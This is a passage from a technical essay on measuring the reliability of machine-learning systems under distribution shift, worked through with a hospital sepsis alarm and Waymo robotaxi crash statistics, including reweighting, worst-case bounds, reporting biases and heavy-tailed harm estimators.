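| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
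|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could publish AUCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same alarm on identical patients. The definition with the highest AUC does not give the highest share of correct alarms, because fewer patients meet it.

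### Different patients, different frequencies

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that supplied the data and the one in which people will use the system. Let x be everything in a patient's record and y be whether the patient has sepsis. The probability of the pair splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

Statisticians name a shift after the part of the distribution that changes. In a covariate shift, the hospital has a different mix of patients, so P(x) changes, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before. In a prevalence shift, sepsis becomes rarer or more common, so P(y) changes, but septic patients look the same as before. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same record now carries a different risk. A new definition of sepsis has this effect, because some patients who met the old definition don't meet the new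 one.

A sepsis model's accuracy can vary greatly with the mix of patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original formula at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. They used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout, so most of that range must come from the patients and from how each hospital tests and treats them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier validations, but those also used different definitions of sepsis, and the 0.83 came from a study that relied on diagnostic codes.

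The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients from the wards. COVID-19 was also a new infection, so the link between the recorded signs and sepsis may have changed too.

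The effect of frequency is a matter of arithmetic. In the 2021 study, the alarm flagged 33% of septic stays and 17% of the others. If both percentages stayed the same at a hospital where only 2.2% of patients develop sepsis, the share of alarms that are correct would be

(0.022 × 0.33) / (0.022 × 0.33 + 0.978 × 0.17) ≈ 4%,

down from 12% at Michigan. Staff would have to assess 24 flagged patients to find one case instead of eight. The AUC would not change at all, because it compares septic patients with the others however many there are of each. A hospital that knows only the AUC therefore can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

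Hospitals seldom differ by only one kind of shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A difference in prevalence alone would not have changed the AUC. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions.

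### Training the alarm on local records

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. The four health systems in the 2026 study trained it locally and then followed 227,091 encounters. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of cases.

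| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own AUCs, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. It still performed well when researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But the meaning of a score of 30 varied by site. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed more than 40% of the cases at Michigan.

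The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that linked the original alarm to fewer deaths from sepsis. That study used billing codes to identify patients from before and after the hospital introduced the alarm, so some of the improvement could come from staff recording milder cases as sepsis.

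### What records without diagnoses can't show

A hospital considering a sepsis alarm has plenty of patient records, but it may not reliably know which of those patients had sepsis. If it doesn't, it can run the alarm on the records to see how often it goes off, but it can't work out how often the alarm is wrong.

The error rate is the sum, over all possible records x, of

P(x) × P(the alarm is wrong | x).

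The first factor comes from the records. The second depends on whether patients with that record have sepsis, which x does not determine. Two hospitals could have the same records and alarms, while most flagged patients at one had sepsis and none did at the other.

Assumptions can fill the gap, and the answer then depends on which one the analyst picks. Suppose the original alarm moves to a hospital where it flags 20% of patients instead of 18%. If the shift is purely one of prevalence, the alarm still flags 33% of septic patients and 17% of the others, and the sepsis rate π must satisfy

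0.33π + 0.17(1 − π) = 0.20.

Epidemiologists have estimated disease rates from imperfect tests in this way since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978. With unrounded percentages, the estimated sepsis rate π is 18%, and 30% of the alarms are correct. But the new hospital might have the same sepsis rate as Michigan and more patients with other illnesses. In that case, the alarm flags 19% of the patients without sepsis, and only 11% of the alarms are correct. The records fit both accounts, but an administrator who believes the first will think the alarm has improved.

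Comparing records can still give a useful warning. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, applies this idea to software that recognises traffic signs. The program collects a small batch of new images, 15 in their test, and measures how far the distribution of pixel values is from that of the training images. If the distance is small, the car acts on the software's answer. If it is larger, the program asks for more data, and if it is very large, a human takes over. Experts have to choose the cut-off points because no published standard sets them. A large distance is a good reason to distrust the software, but a small one is weak evidence about its error rate. For example, if hospitals adopted a new definition of sepsis tomorrow, a sepsis alarm's error rate could change even though the records looked the same and the distance was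 zero.

### Reweighting the old results

If labelled results from the old hospital are all there is, an analyst can give more weight to the patients who are more common at the new one. Each old case gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and the weighted average of the errors estimates the error rate at the new hospital.

Suppose that 80% of the tested patients were in the emergency department, where the alarm was wrong 10% of the time, and 20% were in intensive care, where it was wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is 16%. At the new hospital, half the patients are in each department, so emergency cases get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and intensive-care cases a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate becomes

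0.625 × 0.8 × 10% + 2.5 × 0.2 × 40% = 25%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases carry much of the weight. In this example, 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. If the new hospital has a burns unit and the old one had none, the weight for burns patients is infinite and the correction can't be calculated for them.

Reweighting requires the ratio between the two distributions for every kind of patient, and the risk for a given record must be the same at both hospitals. Unlabelled records from the two hospitals are enough to estimate the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to predict which hospital a record came from and convert its odds into weights. This works well with a handful of variables, but with hundreds the classifier may distinguish the hospitals by trivial differences in record-keeping, which makes the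 weights huge or close to zero.

The assumption about risk is harder to defend, and records without diagnoses can't test it. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, at one institution, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each department had, so the true difference may be smaller. Even so, an analyst who leaves the department out of x assumes that a given laboratory result means the same in both departments.

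### A worst case over nearby distributions

An analyst who doesn't know the new distribution may still be able to say that it is within some distance of the old one. The highest failure rate under any distribution within that distance is then a valid upper bound on the failure rate under the new distribution.

One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The system fails" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most the distance. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses under test conditions and the distance is 0.02, it fails in use at most

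0.001 + 0.02 = 2.1%

of the time. Another measure is the largest ratio between the two distributions. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, then failures are at most ten times as common, and the bound is 1%. Both calculations treat the tested failure rate as known. If it is itself a 95% bound from test data, the result also holds with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate in the tests | Bound if the distance is at most 0.02 | Bound if no situation is more than 10 times as common |
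|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2.0001% | 0.001% |

With total variation, better test results soon stop lowering the bound on the failure rate. A distance of 0.02 allows 2% of all uses to be situations that never came up in the tests, and the system might fail in every one of them. A limit on the ratio rules out such situations, so the bound keeps falling as the tested rate falls. The extra tests that Bishop and Povyakalo recommend for rare kinds of reactor accident work by keeping this ratio small.

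The bound is only as good as the argument for the radius, the distance or ratio that the analyst allows. The analyst can use data to show that a radius is too small. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth and 7.1% in Oregon, so the distance between those two populations is at least 0.049, more than twice the 0.02 in the example, and the ratio is at least 3.2. Showing that a radius is large enough is harder, because there is always another event to compare, such as sepsis in diabetics over 80 with a normal temperature. The distance has to cover outcomes as well as records, and a hospital without diagnoses can't measure the outcomes.

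In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (2023), Souradeep Dutta, Michele Caprio and colleagues applied the worst-case idea to automatic controllers. They sought a guarantee that holds over a large family of distributions, not just the one the tests came from. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about how the system will behave, and used it to help choose which situations to simulate next. They tried the method on simulated robots whose controllers had learned by trial and error, and reported useful guarantees for systems with many dimensions. Applying such a guarantee to a real robot would still require arguing that the distribution of conditions it meets belongs to the family and that the simulator is accurate.

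### Monitoring after release

A hospital can also check the claim while the alarm is in use. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions behind a safety argument instead of the danger itself. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and steers around obstacles. Before launch, engineers prove that the vehicle will neither lose the pipeline nor hit anything if six assumptions hold. One is that the vehicle responds to commands as the engineers' model predicts, which could fail in a strong current. Another is that its sonar software never overlooks an obstacle, which could fail in murky water.

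During the mission, a monitor for each component estimates the probability that its assumptions hold, and a formula combines the estimates. The proof applies if all the assumptions are true, so the probability that they are all true is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. This bound can be too low, because a vehicle often comes to no harm when an assumption fails. To tighten it, Ruchkin and colleagues count only the assumptions that matter at that moment. The assumption that the software overlooks no obstacles, for example, is irrelevant when it has just detected one. (Their printed formula has this backwards and counts that assumption only when the software has detected an obstacle.) They also warn against multiplying the probabilities, because a blurred sonar image can break several assumptions at once. The paper sets out a plan, and they were still building the monitors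 when they wrote it.

A hospital could monitor some of the assumptions behind a sepsis alarm in the same way, by tracking how quickly blood counts arrive, which departments the patients are in and how often the alarm goes off. Tracking how often it goes off would have picked up the jump in alerts at the start of the pandemic. The hospital would have needed the patients' outcomes to learn whether the alarm had become less accurate.

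The more septic patients a hospital treats, the sooner it can detect that its alarm has become less accurate. An alarm's sensitivity is the share of cases it catches. If that falls from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 150 septic patients to have an 80% chance of noticing, assuming it accepts a 5% risk of a false warning. Michigan recorded 1,345 such patients in four months, so it would need about two weeks. Two small rural hospitals in the Massachusetts study had 102 between them in five and a half months. Each would need about 16 months on its own, and by then its patients or its laboratory might have changed again.

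The outcomes also have to be independent of the alarm. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient also shows signs of organ trouble, a false alarm is then recorded as a correct one. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated never counts as a miss. Both errors make the alarm look better. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2026 study, and point out that recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the alarm's scores from staff for about five months. Hospitals can do this before they switch an alarm on, but it is much harder afterwards. The hospitals in Wong's study could not do it because they already depended on the alerts.

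### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this problem by setting requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.

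A company that wanted to sell Spanish hospitals a sepsis alarm built on data from three American organisations would have to explain why those patients are similar enough, or add data from patients who are. Article 10 would also require it to record its assumptions about what the data measure. This might have exposed the weakness in Epic's labels early, because Epic would have had to write down that it used a billing code to identify sepsis and a doctor's order to mark when it began. But Article 10 regulates the data sets and doesn't require a measured error rate at each hospital, so a company could comply and still be wrong about how well its alarm works at a particular one. Under other articles, the company must collect information on performance throughout the system's life, and a hospital that controls the input data must make sure they suit the system's purpose.

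These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A sepsis alarm would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

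Technical standards are meant to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into procedures. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised for the Act, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting such a standard for the quality and governance of data sets. An international standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024), defines ways to measure properties such as balance and representativeness. A company that uses these measures still has to choose the target population and decide how large a difference is acceptable. For example, it must decide whether data with a sepsis rate of 7% are suitable for a hospital with a rate of 2%.

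## Crash statistics and heavy-tailed harm in robotaxis

A large hospital can recheck its sepsis alarm within weeks because it treats many septic patients. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company with driverless cars may need years to learn whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to go. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers takes

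3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries were about 70 times as frequent, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in two months. Estimating the death rate to within 20% is much harder. That takes about 96 deaths, and at the human rate they would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

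RAND warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that it could be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many were on the roads. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now has a great many on the roads. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at their recent pace they would have passed 275 million about a week later.

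### Waymo's record

Every few months, Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same number of miles on ordinary streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
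| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of rare independent events. They also treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate comes from billions of miles of driving.

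The reduction in serious crashes has grown with each recent release. It was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and 95% at 271 million. Judging from these percentages, the number of serious crashes seems to have stayed at three while the miles increased. That is good news, but the count may lag behind the miles because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and lists its severity as unknown until it obtains the report. Two more serious crashes added late would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

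The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Intersections still show the largest reduction in the newer data, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% lower than expected, at 88 against 169, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

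In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 32% of the human rate (95% interval 25% to 40%), and its rate of injury crashes was 19% of the human rate (11% to 32%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference.

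Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for the other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. The mix can show that a fleet has relatively few intersection crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes, because doubling every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

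### Which severities the miles can resolve

The rarer a crash outcome, the more miles a fleet must drive to show that its rate is below the human benchmark. The table gives the minimum distance needed to show this with 95% confidence, assuming no such crash occurs, and the time Waymo's fleet would take to drive it at its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time |
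|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | a day and a half |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 8 months |

The fatal rate comes from the IIHS study, in which human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles. This rate is about twice RAND's, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of people killed. A fleet's record consists of its own vehicles' crashes, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles too. For example, if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles.

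Human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in at least two. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a report on a Tucson news site, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and fled. Neither account blames Waymo's car, but both crashes count because the human figure also includes vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong.

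A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the record just misses the usual 5% standard. A record of only one fatal crash would have met it, because the chance of one or fewer is under 2%. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference. RAND's calculation, which compares deaths per mile with the national rate, would now require about 580 million miles with no further deaths.

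### Choosing the human drivers

A claim that robotaxis crash less than humans needs a reference population, a specific group of human drivers to compare them with. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights small areas of each city by how much its own cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are not reported to the police.

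These adjustments can be larger than the effect of the technology. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. Dividing their rates by 0.68 applies the same correction Waymo used, and the difference that remains is mainly due to geography.

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS human rate | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
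|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks agree almost exactly after the correction. In San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the IIHS one, probably because Waymo's cars work mostly in the dense centre while the IIHS area includes much quieter places. Weighting by location is reasonable, since a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with downtown's crash rate, but the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting. Even against the lowest human rates in the table, Waymo's cars have 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes, so the direction of the result is the same with either benchmark.

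Location does not account for all differences in crash risk. Waymo's researchers found that crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so the company cannot adjust for time of day. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash in the same conditions. Speed limits may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. None of the cities has much snow, so the record contains no evidence about driving in it.

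Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of situations in automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets avoids part of this problem. Roadworks or a football match can make a district more dangerous, but they do so for both groups, and nobody has to list them in advance.

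Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and they consider it equally legitimate to ask how well a person could drive. To make that comparison, Waymo would need to know how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which no public source records. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), other critics say that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with all human-driven cars, including old ones, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking.

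Waymo's advantage remains large when the comparison is limited to drivers of the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Emergency braking also cannot explain an 80% reduction. By Waymo's account, it halves the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, and those are only about a quarter of all crashes.

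Empty cars are a more serious problem for the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, and fewer people in a crash means fewer injuries. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on anyone being inside, is just as large. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference. Injuries avoided because a car was empty also benefit the public, unless the empty cars add traffic.

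### Which crashes enter the record

Until June 2025, American rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Human drivers generally report only crashes with injuries or substantial damage, and they leave out many of those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the incident. They answered yes, maybe or no, and counted "maybe" as yes. Their results depend heavily on this judgment.

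| Waymo reports counted | Crashes in 50 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 per million |
|---|---|---|
| All public-road crashes | 372 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 88% lower |

Dividing the raw reports by the miles would make Waymo's cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. The middle row is the most defensible. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes across all companies. If all seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity caused injuries, the injury rate would rise from 19% of the human rate to about 28%.

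Underreporting is less of a problem for serious crashes, since a crash that sets off an airbag is hard to hide. Minor crashes can no longer be compared between robotaxis and human drivers. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash that causes no injury and less than $1,000 of damage if its car hit something, but usually need not report it if another car hit its car. No data on human drivers have this asymmetry, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing rates of property damage.

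The reports also take a long time to process by hand. The IIHS study came out in July 2026, but its data end in December 2024, and Waymo's cars drove about four times as far in between as they had before. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

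### Shared faults and new software

Poisson intervals assume that crashes occur independently. Millions of human drivers make separate mistakes, but the roughly 4,000 cars in Waymo's fleet run much the same software, so a fault that causes one crash can cause several. If crashes came in groups of five, the interval would be about √5 = 2.2 times as wide. Even then, the upper limit on Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be 76% below the human rate. The interval for serious crashes would widen more, because it is based on only three crashes. If one software fault caused all three, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would rise from 15% of the human rate to about 29%. Waymo publishes an identifier for each crash, so anyone can look for runs of similar ones.

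Software also changes during data collection. Waymo pools the miles from every release since 2020, so its average crash rate combines different versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the data would make each part less precise, and that researchers who study features such as emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' versions. The miles also lean towards recent software, since 37% of them date from the first half of 2026. But if a new release were worse than its predecessors, the pooled average would take a long time to show it. One month with twice the usual number of injury crashes would raise the overall rate by only about 6%.

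At the other extreme, an analyst could restart the count with each release. Each release would then have to run for as long as the earlier table shows before its own record could support a claim. That would take about four weeks for serious injuries and eight months without a fatal crash for deaths. A compromise is to carry over some confidence from earlier releases using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with a stated belief. The company would have to use tests of the new release to defend its belief that an update rarely makes the cars worse. Waymo says it evaluates each release against acceptance criteria before using it, and afterwards treats the crash record as a check on the process.

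### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had passed its stopped buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to update their software, but the district reported further violations afterwards. These violations don't appear in Waymo's crash figures because the cars hit nobody. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars in Austin had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and no serious ones.

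An invented calculation shows how little such a fault can affect an average. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 50,000 miles, wrongly passes one in five, and injures a child on one in 1,000 of those occasions. The fault causes one injury in

50,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 250 million miles.

Waymo's cars have about 168 injury crashes over that distance, so the total would become 169. Parents would still be right to object to a car that ignores one bus in five. The district's count doesn't include the buses for which the cars stopped, so it can't be used to calculate the real proportion. Without that proportion, nobody can compare the cars with human drivers, who also pass buses.

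The remedy is to make a separate claim about buses and test it separately. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired software passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If encounters occur once per 50,000 miles, collecting that many would take 150 million miles of ordinary driving, but a team with a few buses on a closed road could stage them much sooner. The staged encounters would need to vary in light, angle and road layout as real ones do.

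According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Even a carefully calculated crash rate does not include such things.

### Average harm per mile

The comparisons so far count crashes. An insurer or a city might prefer to know the average harm per mile, with a death weighted far more heavily than a bruise. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, data alone cannot put a useful upper limit on this average, because fatal crashes too rare to appear in the data could still raise it substantially.

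Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, divided into 20 stretches of 5 million. The harm comes to $1 million in each of ten stretches, $2 million in each of nine, and $15 million in the remaining one, which includes a death valued at $13 million. The total is $43 million, or 43 cents a mile. If human drivers cause 40 cents of harm a mile, the fleet is slightly worse.

Two popular estimators for heavy-tailed data give a different answer. One is a trimmed mean, which here drops the lowest and highest 5% of the values. That removes one stretch of $1 million and the stretch with the only death. The other 18 average $1.5 million, or 30 cents a mile, which makes the fleet look 25% safer than human drivers.

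The median of means has three steps:

1. Choose a number of groups, k, before seeing the data, and divide the n observations into k groups of equal size.
2. Calculate the mean of each group.
3. Take the median of those means.

With five groups of four stretches, the group that contains the death might average $4.75 million and the other four $1.5 million each. The median of the five averages is then $1.5 million, again 30 cents a mile.

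The median of means nevertheless has a guarantee, provided the variance is finite. Let σ be the standard deviation of one observation. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of a group of n/k observations is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean at least three quarters of the time. The median can be further away than that only if at least half the groups are. If the groups are independent, the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8). To limit the error probability to δ, the analyst sets k to 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, and gets an error of at most about

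σ × √(32 ln(1/δ) / n).

The benefit appears only at high confidence. The table compares this margin with the one that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the ordinary mean.

| Confidence | Ordinary mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 σ/√n | 9.8 σ/√n |
| 99% | 10 σ/√n | 12.2 σ/√n |
| 99.9% | 32 σ/√n | 15 σ/√n |
| 99.99% | 100 σ/√n | 17 σ/√n |

In the example, an exact calculation gives about 90% confidence with five groups. If fatal crashes happen once per 100 million miles in the long run, σ and the margin of error are both about $3 million per stretch. The true average could therefore be as high as $4.5 million per stretch, more than twice the human figure. The guarantee is correct, but anyone who reads only the 30-cent estimate will think the fleet is safer than human drivers.

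More miles would correct the median of means but not a trimmed mean that always discards 5% of the data. With 20,000 stretches, about 5% would include a death, and the trim would remove nearly all of them, so the trimmed mean would stay near 30 cents however far the fleet drove. The median of means with five groups begins to reflect deaths once most groups contain at least one, which here takes about 69 million miles per group. With 20,000 stretches, every group would contain many deaths, so the estimate would approach the true 43 cents. A trimmed mean can have a similar guarantee if it discards a shrinking share as the data grow.

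| Method | What the analyst must know about the tail |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean with Hoeffding's inequality | the largest possible harm |
| Ordinary mean with Chebyshev's inequality | a limit on the variance |
| Median of means | a limit on the variance |
| Mean with a fixed 5% trim | that the discarded values add almost nothing to the average |
| Count of crashes above a set severity | nothing |

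A limit on the variance of harm seems easy to defend for one car, which can hurt only the people near it, but is harder to defend for a fleet because a faulty update or a successful hacker could affect thousands of cars on the same day. Such an event would break the assumption of independence and could cause far more harm than any crash in the record.

### A separate claim for each severity

As the last row of the table suggests, an alternative is to make separate claims about injury, serious and fatal crashes, each with its own interval. Waymo's figures already take nearly this form. Readers can then see that the first two claims have strong support but the claim about deaths does not yet have enough, which a single average would hide. With two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 6.3 crashes, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 2.2. At $13 million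 each, the two crashes add about 10 cents a mile to the average harm, but 6.3 would add 30 cents. An upper limit on average harm also requires a ceiling on the cost of a fatal crash, since some kill several people.

Simulation can add evidence about crash severities that are too rare to measure from the miles driven. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because human drivers caused these crashes, they include no situations that are dangerous only for software.

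*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a way to search for such situations and still estimate how often they cause harm. A statistical model of earlier tests predicts where failures are likely. Testers then draw a share α of new tests from that region and the rest from normal operation, and weight each result by how common the situation is in normal use compared with the tests. Because the share 1 − α still comes from normal operation, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the tests are aimed at the dangerous region, no result counts more than double, so one unlucky draw cannot dominate the estimate the way one death dominates the average harm. The method gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which DNV says depends on an accurate simulator and the right distribution of operating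 conditions.

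## Sampling and grading errors in language-model benchmarks

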